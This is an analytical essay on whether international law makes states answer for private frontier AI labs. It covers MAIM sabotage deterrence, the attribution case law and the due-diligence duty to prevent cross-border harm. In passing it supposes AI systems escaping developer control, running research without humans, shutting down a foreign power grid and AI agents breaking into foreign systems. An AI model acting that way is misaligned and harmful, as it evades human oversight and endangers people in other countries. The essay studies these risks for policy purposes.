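# Holding states responsible for the AI projects of private firms on their territory

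## Why a threat against a government is expected to stop a company

State responsibility is the body of international law that determines when a state has committed a wrong and what it then owes. Its rules developed around the conduct of governments and their soldiers, police and officials. They mostly do not cover private companies, which build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence. A country that feels endangered by a foreign company's AI project will therefore tend to take its complaint, or its threat, to a government that neither owns nor runs the project. The best-known proposal for keeping the peace between the United States and China over AI more or less assumes that the country can make that government answer for the company.

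A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its home state is the country where it has its legal seat and from which its managers run it. The host state is the country where the activity physically happens, such as where the data centre is. When an American lab trains a model in Texas, the United States is both home and host state. If the lab rents computers abroad, the two states differ, and a rival state has to choose which government to threaten.

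Training a model means using thousands of specialised chips to adjust its internal numbers, over weeks or months, until it performs well. Deploying it means putting the finished model into use, either by customers or within the company. Governments know less about both than the companies do. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI and that the US government is trying to catch up.

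### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Superintelligence here means AI that is vastly better than human experts at nearly every intellectual task. A state that alone possessed it might develop weapons that cancel out its rivals' nuclear forces, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. In either case, the three reason, rivals will threaten to sabotage the project and carry out the threat if they must. The expectation of sabotage should then deter any state from bidding for dominance. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in allusion to the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

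*Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an escalating series of threats: covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. MIRI takes the parties to be the governments of the United States and China, each both making and receiving the threat. MIRI also reads the regime as having a domestic half, in which each government limits AI development at home while coercing the other into doing the same. This domestic half, which is the one that involves companies, gets much less attention.

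MAIM is called deterrence, though much of it may be compellence. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* draws the usual distinction, based on Thomas Schelling's account. Deterrence means threatening someone so that they do not start something. Compellence means threatening them so that they stop or change what they have already started, and it may involve some force. Once a state has used force, deterrence has failed. The frontier labs are already training ever more capable models, so a demand to halt them is at least partly compellence. Such a demand is harder on the government that receives it, because voters would see it shut a famous company under foreign pressure, whereas few people would notice if it never let a project begin.

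MIRI distinguishes between deterrence by denial, which makes the unwanted project likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens enough harm elsewhere that the other side would be worse off even if the project succeeded. Sabotaging a training run is a form of denial, which works the same way whether a government or a private firm owns the chips and needs nobody's consent. Punishment falls on the whole country and affects the project only if the government then pressures the company. MIRI doubts that sabotage could guarantee failure, and concludes that MAIM would probably have to fall back on punishment to be a strong enough deterrent. If that is right, MAIM depends far more on a government's control over its own firms than the talk of disabled data centres would suggest.

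### Where the companies come in

The case for MAIM often mentions companies, but rarely as the party being threatened. Hendrycks most wants to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and so design their own successors. In Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, he gives the example of OpenAI going from some 200 researchers to 100,000, all of them world class and working at a hundred times human speed. A few sentences later, "a state" controls the result and threatens the others. To explain how easily China could watch American progress, he cites a flaw in the office chat program Slack that would expose the companies xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

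The host, Kevin Frazier, asked what responsibility the labs have. Hendrycks answered that he assumed they would go as fast as they could. "I'm not thinking they're going to voluntarily halt," he said. He suggested more modest tasks for them, such as testing models for malicious uses before release and adding safeguards. He also expected tort law, under which people can sue for harm done to them, to impose some restraint on AI agents. These are sensible measures, but none of them would end a project to build superintelligence, and he leaves that to states.

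RAND, an American policy research institute, published a criticism by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, on 13 March 2025. Mazarr's later *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates their argument that the threat is not credible, that intelligence about a rival's progress would be too poor to justify starting a war, and that the two powers could end up in a hair-trigger standoff. Mazarr's restatement does not mention the ownership of the labs, but Iskander Rehman, the commentary's lead author, discusses it in the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*.

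Rehman points out that governments kept the scientists of the Manhattan Project and its Soviet counterpart in isolation. Cold War deterrence theory then developed around unitary states that tightly controlled countable arsenals. In AI the private sector leads, and important military technology might develop outside the US government's control, or even without its knowledge. In a crisis a company might "freelance" by refusing to share a key technology with Washington, or by launching its own cyber espionage against a foreign rival and setting off a conflict that no government had chosen. Rehman is writing about nuclear stability rather than MAIM, but his argument easily extends to MAIM. A threat can only change the behaviour of whoever makes the decisions, and the threatened government makes few of the decisions about AI.

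In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney models the United States and China each as a single actor. He says this is somewhat accurate for China but acknowledges that in America many independent companies make key decisions. He keeps the simplification because he expects the US government to take a more active role once China begins to attack AI projects.

Delaney's expectation seems reasonable, but it has the American government taking charge only after the sabotage has started, when deterrence has by definition failed. It still supports a case for compellence, in which China attacks a few data centres, the American government responds by taking control of the labs, and the two governments bargain. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) accepts something close to this, saying that early, limited attacks can themselves signal that a line has been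 crossed. The essay replies to critics, including RAND, but does not address the private ownership of the labs. It cites frontier companies' plans as proof that a recursion is coming, then discusses what follows if a state undertakes one.

There is some evidence that governments can get more involved without being attacked first. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that both governments are increasing their oversight, and that whether either takes full control depends on how it perceives the risks and on leaps in the technology. It also mentions the public confrontation in early 2026 between the US Department of War and Anthropic over military uses of AI, which shows that the government and the lab were not yet the single actor the theory describes.

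Mazarr's alternative to MAIM avoids the difficulty because it does not involve stopping a company. Under his proposal, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and each government could keep that promise by restraining its own forces, whoever owns the labs.

### From the threat to the data centre

For a threat against a government to end a private project without any sabotage, five things have to happen in order.

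1. The threatening state convinces the right government that it is serious. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think the United States might mistake a Chinese threat for a bluff, and Delaney adds that China has a history of "final warnings" that came to little. The government may also fail to see what the complaint is about, because most of the world regards training an AI model as a normal commercial activity. And where home state and host state differ, the threat may go to the one with less power over the project.

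2. The government decides to give in. Wildeford and Delaney expect opponents at home to call this weakness or surrender to blackmail. MIRI suggests that private ownership makes inaction more tempting still: officials may let the firms forge ahead for fear that any interference would spoil the country's chance of winning. Rehman and colleagues raised a starker problem, which is that halting a programme costs about as much as having it sabotaged, so that a state might as well carry on. Private ownership could weaken that argument a little. The investors bear much of the loss if the project stops, while the whole country bears the punishment if it does not. How governments have actually chosen between restraining a private actor and defying a foreign threat is a matter of record in other fields.

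3. The government turns its decision into a binding order. In a country under the rule of law, some official must have the legal power to stop the work, and the order may have to survive in court. Rehman mentions the Defense Production Act of 1950 and other emergency powers, along with Abraham Lincoln's takeover of the telegraph network and US control of merchant shipping in the Second World War. In each of these cases, though, the government wanted the industry to work for it. An order to stop working is a different thing, and these precedents do not show that the power exists. An agency also has to know enough about a lab to describe what must stop, and an intelligence recursion is a use of models inside the company, which could begin without any product release to alert the regulator.

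4. The firm obeys. Its executives might sue or stall, or comply on paper while the research goes on under another name. Rehman warns that private developers may evade export controls for profit, and a firm that would do that might treat a halt order no better.

5. The project really ends, and the threatening state believes it. Work that stops in one building can resume on rented machines in another country, or at a competitor that hires the team. Even an honest halt may not satisfy the rival, since Wildeford and Delaney expect compliance with any agreed slowdown to be hard to verify. Schelling's account of deterrence requires assurances as well as threats. If a government expects sabotage whether or not it shuts the lab, it has no reason to shut the lab.

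Delaney's rough estimates for the larger argument are a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that China will then carry out attacks that cause real delay, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will then back down. Multiplied together, these give about 25 percent. Because he treats the United States as one actor, the last estimate has to cover every step from a White House decision to the actual end of the project. If it covered only the decision, and the order, the firm's compliance and the actual end of the project each had an 80 percent chance, the total would fall to about 13 percent. This is not a forecast, since the 80 percent figures are invented and sabotage can delay a project without Washington's help, but it shows how much a few fairly reliable steps can lower the total.

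A threatening state can attack the company's machines itself rather than pressing the host government to stop the company. It then needs a justification, which makes the law relevant again.

### Two legal routes to the state

Hendrycks and Khoja write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, and they expect international norms to grow more tolerant of sabotage in self-defence. Since an act of war is something a state does, their claim treats a lab's project as the state's own, which a government under threat would deny.

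International law offers two ways to hold a state responsible despite that denial. Both require showing an internationally wrongful act, meaning conduct that is attributable to a state and breaches one of its international obligations. The first is to show that the company's act counts as the state's own, for instance because the company was acting on the government's instructions. Lawyers call this attribution. (In cybersecurity, the same word means finding out who carried out an attack.) The second is to treat the act as the company's but fault the state for failing to prevent it. States have a duty of due diligence, which requires them to take reasonable measures against serious harm to other states from their territory. For example, a government that had no part in the 2026 break-ins by American AI agents in Germany and Australia might still have to explain what it had done to prevent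 them.

Attribution, where a state can prove it, treats the government and the company as the single actor that MAIM's deterrence theorists have been assuming. Rehman mentions proposals for compacts in which labs give Washington early access to their models in return for intelligence and federal sites for data centres. Such deals would give the government more control over the labs, but also give a rival more grounds to argue that a lab works for the state. The other route, due diligence, treats government and company as separate and concerns only how hard the government tried. A home state that issues a proper halt order and does its best to enforce it may have fully met its duty, even if the company evades the order and finishes the model elsewhere.

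## When a company's conduct counts as the state's own

Most arguments about attribution start from the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of the text as customary law, which binds states through their own settled practice. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), a guide from a security policy centre in Geneva, still follows the Commission's categories.

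By default, the conduct of private people and companies is not the state's. The Commission notes that the law could in theory make a state answer for every company incorporated there, but does not, because state responsibility is meant to cover the state as an organisation and because private actors make their own decisions. An American lab's training runs are therefore not acts of the United States merely because the company, its staff and its computers are American. Conduct stays private unless it fits one of a closed list of exceptions or states have agreed on a special rule. Attributing conduct to a state does not by itself establish that the state breached an obligation.

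### The exceptions

Under Article 4, the conduct of a state organ is the conduct of the state. Organs include ministries, armies, courts and local councils, even when they do commercial work, and a government cannot avoid responsibility by denying an agency official status. The Commission says in a footnote that official guidance to private companies is an act of the state. If a ministry quietly urges a lab to hurry, the state is responsible for urging it, though not necessarily for what the lab then does.

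Article 5 covers bodies that domestic law empowers to exercise public authority, and these can include private companies. One of the Commission's examples is a railway company with police powers. Its policing counts as the state's conduct, even without proof that officials controlled it, but its ticket sales do not. The Commission calls the bodies covered by Article 5 a narrow category.

Article 8 covers anyone who acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the particular conduct that the other state is complaining about. For example, a government does not direct a lab's hacking just by picking the lab's chief executive. Article 11 covers private conduct that a state later "acknowledges and adopts" as its own.

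Which article applies matters a great deal when someone disobeys. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for its organs, and for companies exercising public authority, even when they exceed their powers or ignore orders, so long as they are acting in their official capacity. In the Caire case of 1929, a claims commission held Mexico responsible for two officers who tried to extort money from a Frenchman, failed, took him to their barracks and shot him. By contrast, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private contractor is not generally responsible if the contractor carries them out unlawfully, unless the state had effective control of the operation.

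### What the courts required

Nobody has yet litigated these rules over an AI lab. The leading cases concern militants and armed groups, and they set a high bar.

On 4 November 1979 militants stormed the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. In *Case Concerning United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1980), the International Court of Justice found too little evidence that the militants had been acting for Iran when they attacked. Iran was at first responsible only for its own failure to protect the embassy. Ayatollah Khomeini then endorsed the seizure and declared that most of the hostages would remain until the United States returned the former Shah and his property. The court held that from then on the occupation was an act of Iran and the militants were its agents.

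The Commission reads this narrowly, because governments often praise things without taking responsibility for them. A president who congratulates a lab on a breakthrough has not adopted the project. If a lab stole a foreign rival's files, and the government learned of the theft, kept the files and used them as leverage, the government would be much closer to Iran's position.

In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled on American support for the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. It found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised one of the main contra forces, and had selected its leaders. The court held that this was not enough to attribute the contras' alleged violations of the laws of war to the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the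 alleged violations occurred. The court did attribute the mining of Nicaragua's ports to the United States, because people paid by an American government agency had laid the mines on its instructions and under its agents' supervision.

An international criminal tribunal proposed a looser test in 1999, in its appeal judgment on Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. The judges had to decide whether Bosnian Serb forces had fought on behalf of Yugoslavia, because that determined which rules of war applied to him. They held that "overall control" was enough. Yugoslavia had to have helped plan and supervise the forces' military operations, not just financed and equipped them, but the test didn't require proof that it had ordered each operation.

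A threatened state would prefer this test, but it may not be available against a company. The judgment, as excerpted in IRMCT's *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, treats individuals differently from organised groups. For a single person, or a group without a military organisation, the tribunal still required specific instructions or public approval after the fact. A frontier lab has a hierarchy, but not a military one.

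The International Court of Justice declined to follow Tadić on state responsibility when it decided Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia in 2007. Yugoslavia had given the Bosnian Serb army considerable military and financial support and paid some of its officers. After taking Srebrenica in July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men. The court first considered whether the army depended so completely on Yugoslavia that it was a mere instrument and should count as a state organ. It decided that the army did not meet this test because it had kept some real autonomy. The court then looked for evidence that Yugoslavia had given instructions for the massacres or had effective control over them, rather than over the army's actions in general. It found neither, so the killings did not count as Yugoslavia's acts. Yugoslavia had nevertheless breached a separate duty to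 prevent genocide, because it had influence over the killers and did not use it to try to stop them.

A dissenting opinion in the case calls the effective control test unsuitable for international crimes (International Court of Justice, 2007). The objection has some force, since a government can let an armed group kill for it without ever issuing an order. But a state would still have to meet the majority's test in that court, which also demands "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of such gravity. Chatham House (2026) says the high thresholds of control often make it difficult in practice to attribute the conduct of hackers who work for governments. A state complaining about a lab would have the same trouble, because the most useful evidence would be another government's classified instructions.

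### A frontier lab under five arrangements

A lab's conduct does not become the state's merely because the government licenses the lab, inspects it and perhaps buys its products like any other customer. Article 5 does not cover an activity just because the law allows it as part of general regulation, and the power to forbid an activity is not enough under Article 8. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order making Anthropic withdraw two models did not turn Anthropic's remaining work into the government's. If a licence let a lab exercise a public power, such as inspecting its competitors on the regulator's behalf, the inspections would be the state's conduct, but the lab's own research would not.

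*Tech Giants Threaten to Block Search Engines in Australia* (De Sadeleer and Damjanovic, 2021) considers whether the United States could be responsible for threats by Google and Facebook to withdraw services from Australia, given that American security agencies can require both companies to hand over data. The paper's argument ultimately rests on the American government's failure to prevent the disruption. That is a sounder basis, because an agency's power to demand a company's data does not mean it directed the company's decision to leave a market.

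A defence contract may make a company's conduct the state's own, depending on what the government has ordered. If soldiers use a model to choose targets, the choice is the army's own conduct under Article 4, whoever built the model. If an agency hires a lab to break into a particular foreign network, the state is responsible for the break-in, just as the United States was responsible when people it had hired mined Nicaragua's ports. The same goes for a contract to build a specified superintelligent system. General funding is not enough, even if it pays for most of the lab's computers. The United States funded, trained and armed the contras, and the International Court of Justice still did not attribute their conduct to it.

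The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how little control a large customer may have over its supplier. *Code of War* (Bechrakis, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let its model Claude be used beyond the company's "red lines", and that in March 2026 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from labelling the company a supply chain risk. In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A rival state would be in an awkward position if it claimed that Anthropic was under Washington's control, because Washington had won a case by arguing roughly the opposite.

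Owning shares in a company does not by itself make a state responsible for the company's conduct. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal refused to treat a seizure of property by Iran's national oil company as Iran's own act, because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct the seizure. The tribunal did attribute conduct to the state in other cases, where the state had used its ownership to bring about a particular result. So a passive stake in an AI lab, like the stake of about 10 percent that the US government took in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, would not make the lab's work the government's. Nor would a stake of 100 percent if officials left the managers alone.

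China's special management shares, often called golden shares, are small holdings with unusual rights attached. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies took 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and also develops frontier models. The stake came with the right to name one of three directors. One director cannot run a company alone, and the share by itself does not meet any of the tests for attribution. Neither do the Communist Party committees inside Chinese firms or the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. All of these make it easy for officials to instruct a company, but Article 8 applies only if they actually did so or otherwise directed the conduct. If the director passed on a ministry's order to train a particular model and the company complied, the training would be China's act, though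 an outsider would struggle to prove it. Foreign governments may well be right to assume that a Chinese lab will do as Beijing wishes, but still be unable to attribute its work to China in law.

Proof is likely to be much easier when a government compels production, because it issues a formal order. If it orders a lab to train a model for the armed forces, the lab is acting on instructions, even if it is reluctant. The order does not cover the lab's other products, and it does not necessarily cover a crime the lab commits while carrying it out, such as stealing a competitor's data to meet the deadline. The Commission's test is whether the unlawful act was really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it.

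Full nationalisation usually makes a lab's conduct the state's own, but this depends on the form it takes. The Cairo Review warns that the word "nationalisation" can obscure as much as it clarifies. If the government makes the lab part of a ministry, the lab becomes an organ of the state, and the state is responsible for everything its staff do in their official capacity. If the government buys the shares but leaves the lab as a separate company, the rules on shareholdings still apply. That looks odd for the most drastic of the five arrangements, but it probably would not matter for long, because a government that had nationalised a lab to win a race would soon give it detailed instructions.

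### Control and exposure

Under these rules, the more closely a government runs a lab, the more of the lab's conduct it must answer for. Closer control also gives the government a better chance of stopping a dangerous project when a rival demands it. Suppose a team secretly finishes a model that the government has banned. If the lab is private and licensed, the government can reply that the team acted on its own and that officials did what they reasonably could, but if the lab is part of a ministry, the team's disobedience is no defence under Article 7. A cautious legal adviser might therefore recommend against close government control of frontier AI labs, even though a threat against the government is least likely to work when it has little control over them.

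Government oversight of an AI lab could make the lab's conduct attributable to the state, but this risk is smaller than it first appears. Attribution depends on whether the state directs the conduct, and to stop a lab, a government mostly needs the powers to inspect and forbid. It can acquire both without directing the lab's work. The distinction is harder to maintain if officials sit in on research meetings and start to set the schedule, but a competent regulator can avoid that.

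Keeping its distance from a company does not fully protect a state either. The International Court of Justice did not attribute the Srebrenica genocide to Yugoslavia, but it still found that Yugoslavia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide, because it had influence over the perpetrators and failed to use it. A government that can restrain a lab but refuses to could face a similar complaint under the duty of due diligence.

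Fear of legal responsibility probably doesn't weigh heavily in these decisions either. The United States announced in 1985, while Nicaragua's case against it was under way, that it would no longer accept the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction, and China does not accept it. A finding of attribution would matter mainly because it could justify retaliation by the injured state. Governments choosing whether to take over a lab will probably care more about winning, secrecy and cost.

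### Data centres in orbit

Space law has a special rule of the kind the Commission allows for. Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states internationally responsible for their "national activities" in space, including those of private companies, without requiring proof that the state instructed the companies or had effective control over them. The article also requires the appropriate state to authorise those companies and supervise them continuously. The rule was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted to reserve space for governments, and the United States, which wanted to allow companies to operate there.

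This used to have little to do with computing. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud put an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train AI, into orbit. Google announced the same month that it would launch two test satellites carrying its own AI chips by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. Orbit is attractive because it offers nearly constant sunlight for power. But the United States could be responsible for a training run in orbit even if it would not be responsible for the same run by the same company in Texas.

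It is uncertain how far that responsibility extends. Operating the satellite is plainly an activity in space, and the calculations on board probably are too. It is less clear that Article VI covers what a customer on the ground later does with the finished model. The treaty does not define "national activities", so if a British lab rented an American company's satellite, both governments might have a claim to be the appropriate supervisor. Some lawyers read Article VI as imposing a strict duty to supervise companies, rather than fully attributing their conduct to the state. On either reading, a rival state would have to identify an obligation that the training had broken.

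Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes a state responsible for private space activities however loosely it supervises them, which removes the incentive to supervise loosely. States could adopt the same rule for AI on Earth, which would largely end arguments about whether a state had effective control over a lab. But the United States would then be responsible for every frontier lab within its borders, so it would probably refuse.

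## The duty to prevent harm that crosses borders

Due diligence, unlike attribution, concerns only the government's own conduct. The International Court of Justice confirmed this in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It said that states have their own duty to regulate private emitters and are responsible if they fail to. Some governments had argued that emissions by private companies are not acts of the state, but the court answered that the emissions don't need to be attributed to the state. A country worried about a foreign AI lab would still have to show that the duty covers AI, and lawyers disagree about that.

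### From a smelter to the climate

The duty to prevent cross-border harm began with a case about air pollution. A private company ran a smelter at Trail in British Columbia, about ten miles north of the American border. Its sulphur dioxide damaged crops, trees and soil in Washington State, according to a case summary by UNEP, the UN's environment agency. In 1931 a joint commission put the damage at $350,000, which Canada agreed to pay, but the pollution continued and the two governments went to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing". It held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and imposed controls under which the smelter could keep running. Later courts have settled on a more modest duty to take care. Canada had consented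 to the arbitration, and few governments would do the same over a frontier lab.

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, with serious loss of life. Nobody proved who had laid the mines. In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, because Albania must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships. The court inferred this knowledge from circumstantial evidence, since a state's control over its own territory makes it hard for outsiders to get direct proof. It cited every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. This is the broadest version of the duty, as it is not limited to fumes or rivers. But the court also held unanimously that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the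 channel for mines three weeks after the explosions, so a state that suspects another may not simply enter its territory to collect evidence.

The International Law Commission (2001) set out the duty in detail in its Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities. The Articles cover lawful activities, so a complaining state can demand precautions without proving that the activity itself breaks any rule. They never became a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the project for the Commission, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly only took note of them.

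The International Court of Justice backed some of this in its 2010 judgment in the Pulp Mills case. Uruguay had allowed two foreign companies to build pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina, without first informing the two countries' joint river commission as a 1975 treaty required. The court stated the general rule that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid activities on its territory causing significant damage to another state's environment. It held that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties, but found that Argentina had not proved unlawful pollution by the one mill in operation. It refused to order that mill's closure, and the mill kept running. A declaration of breach without a closure order may be about the best result a state complaining about an AI lab could expect from a court.

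The climate opinion came after the UN General Assembly asked the court what states must do about greenhouse gases. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), it was only the court's fifth unanimous advisory opinion. Such opinions are not binding, though governments and other courts take them seriously. The judges held that the duty to prevent harm covers global dangers as well as pollution of one neighbour by another, even when many states and companies contribute and their shares are hard to separate. They added that a state can breach the duty before any damage occurs, which bears on whether developing a dangerous AI system could be unlawful in itself.

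The court called the required standard of care "stringent" partly because scientists have established the risk of climate change beyond dispute. But experts on AI still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and some doubt that one is possible.

### What a careful government would do

The Commission describes the standard as the care expected of "a good Government". *Due Diligence in International Law* (Besson 2023) lists six factors that raise or lower that standard: knowledge of the risk, capacity to act, control over the source, the likelihood of harm, its severity, and the vulnerability of those exposed.

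A government is treated as knowing what it should have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. The Commission judges risk by what a properly informed observer would have seen, and expects governments to keep looking for activities that have become dangerous. Under the climate opinion, states must also seek out the scientific information they need. A government could hardly plead ignorance of the general risk when labs on its territory publish warnings about their own models. It might not know about a particular model that a lab uses only internally, but it would then have to explain why it had no means of finding out.

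The risk must be of significant harm to people, property or the environment in another state. "Significant" means more than detectable but not necessarily serious. The Commission's definition includes a high chance of significant harm and a low chance of disaster, but excludes a very low chance of harm that is merely significant. The risk from frontier models fits most naturally under the low chance of disaster. The climate opinion treats precaution as part of due diligence, so a state may not disregard plausible indications of danger just because the science is uncertain. This weakens a government's possible defence that nobody has shown even a low chance of disaster.

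The Commission expects more vigilance from a rich country with a developed administration than from a poor one, though even a poor country owes a minimum. The United States and China would face the highest standard.

Weak domestic law is a poor excuse for failing to prevent harm. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy, and the United States complained that Britain, as a neutral, should have kept the ship from leaving. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. After the war, arbitrators objected that this overlooked a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. By the same reasoning, an American president could not defend inaction by saying that Congress had never given anyone the power to stop a training run. The case concerned neutrality in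 wartime, but the Commission cites it in explaining the general standard.

A state needs mostly familiar regulation, including laws, an authority to apply them, monitoring and real enforcement. It does not have to run the dangerous business or guarantee that nothing goes wrong. After a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had failed to regulate the industry adequately. In its climate opinion, the court added that states should use readily available technology to reduce a risk, and that non-binding standards can help show what due diligence requires. Labs' voluntary safety tests could therefore be used to judge whether a state has met its duty. If most leading labs test their models for the ability to help build biological weapons, a government that lets one lab skip the test will look careless.

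The standard also rises with the danger, and the Commission wants much stricter rules and more vigorous enforcement for what it calls ultra-hazardous activities. It expects governments to keep up as technology changes, so AI rules that were adequate in 2024 might not be adequate for the models of 2026. The Commission also puts a heavier burden of proof on the state where the activity takes place than on the state that complains, which helps the complaining state when most of the evidence is inside a foreign company.

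### Permission, assessment and warning

The Prevention Articles turn this general duty into a series of procedures. Labs already face some rules in the European Union, the United States and China, but none of these follows the Articles closely. The EU's AI Act has special requirements for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. In the United States, the most developed rules are state laws such as California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. China's main instrument is its 2023 *Interim Measures* on generative AI services.

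Authorisation is the most demanding step. Under Article 6, a state must require prior permission for any activity that carries the relevant risk, and for any major change to such an activity. It must also review activities already under way, and should stop any that it refuses to permit. A frontier AI lab would therefore need a licence for a large training run, and probably a new one before it let its models take over its research. The United States has no general law of this kind, and the order against Anthropic in June 2026 concerned models that already existed. An EU developer must notify the European Commission once its model reaches the threshold, but does not need permission to train it. China comes closest, since many providers must pass a security assessment and register before offering a service to the public. However, the *Interim Measures* exempt models that a company develops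 but does not offer to the Chinese public, and these may include a lab's most dangerous model.

Before permitting a project, a state must have someone assess the possible harm abroad. The company may do the work, but the state must designate an authority to evaluate it and accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. Existing AI rules are weaker on both counts. The EU requires developers to evaluate their models, but the systemic risks they must assess are those "at Union level". China's assessments concentrate on content and domestic security. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to send a state agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, wherever the victims are. An assessment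 could therefore include harm abroad, but no federal authority has to endorse the result.

If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, Article 8 requires the state to notify the countries likely to be affected, share the technical information behind the assessment, and wait up to six months for a reply before deciding whether to authorize the activity. No American, EU or Chinese AI rule requires anything similar for a planned training run. Incident reports go to domestic or European regulators. A lab and its regulator could therefore follow their own laws while the home state failed to meet the Articles' requirements.

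Notification would also be awkward. A frontier model might endanger every country, whereas a smelter has only a few neighbours downwind, and six months is a long time in AI. Article 14 lets a state withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its national security, so long as it shares as much as it can in good faith. The Commission meant this as a narrow exception, but it covers nearly everything a rival would want to know about a frontier model.

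The home state then consults the other country, which can state its concerns but cannot veto the activity. A country that has received no warning can start consultations itself under Article 11 if it gives documented reasons for its concern. During consultations, the home state must, on request, take feasible steps to reduce the risk and, "where appropriate", suspend the activity for a reasonable period. This is probably the closest the Articles come to a right to ask for a pause in AI development. A threatened government might do well to ask for one before threatening sabotage, if only because a refusal would strengthen its case.

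Under Article 10 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm, governments should consider what standards the complaining state applies to similar activities at home. The Commission thinks it might be unreasonable for that state to demand a much higher standard from the other. China, for example, could not easily demand that the United States suspend a training run while Chinese labs continued similar ones. Although the Commission says this factor is not conclusive, it makes the duty far more useful to a country that restrains its own labs or has none.

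### Does the duty cover digital harm?

The Commission limited the Articles to harm from an activity's "physical consequences", partly to exclude the damage that one country's monetary or economic policies do to another. The harm has to follow from the nature of the activity, not from a later policy decision. In the Commission's example, the Articles cover the risk that a stockpile of weapons explodes by accident, but not the risk that its owner uses it in a war.

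This distinction separates the two fears behind MAIM. If a government uses superintelligence to dominate its rivals, the harm comes from a policy decision, so the Articles give the rivals little help. A model that escapes its developers' control and shuts down a foreign power grid is more like the exploding stockpile, but a lawyer for the home state would argue that software, unlike gunpowder, is not physically dangerous in itself. The climate opinion does not settle the matter, because it concerns harm to the environment, not to computer networks.

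Governments have argued about this duty most in cybersecurity. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but non-binding study by international experts, treats due diligence as a legal obligation in cyberspace. Rule 6 requires states not to let their territory be used for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires states to take feasible measures to end such operations. According to *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023), the experts applied the duty to operations that a government should have known about, but did not require it to prevent them in advance or monitor its networks. Under this standard, which is much less demanding than the Prevention Articles, the American government would have to step in once an AI agent was attacking foreign hospitals, but would not have to make the lab test the agent first.

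By 2023 more than 25 states had described cyber due diligence as binding, including France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Argentina denied that such an obligation exists, and Israel said it was not yet binding. New Zealand was unconvinced, and the United States and Britain could not find enough evidence that states follow the rule and regard it as law. Canada reserved its position. UN expert reports use the voluntary wording that states "should not" knowingly allow others to commit wrongful acts from their territory using information technology.

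The sceptics have a reasonable case. Albania conceded the general duty in the Corfu Channel case, so nobody argued it before the court, and Pulp Mills concerned only the environment. In the Bosnian genocide case of 2007, the court expressly declined to say whether states have a general obligation to prevent wrongful acts by others. Much therefore depends on whether cyber due diligence is an old rule applied to new technology or a new one still forming. A state can usually escape a new customary rule by persistently objecting while it forms, but it cannot escape an old one this way. The United States and Britain, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are based, are among the sceptics.

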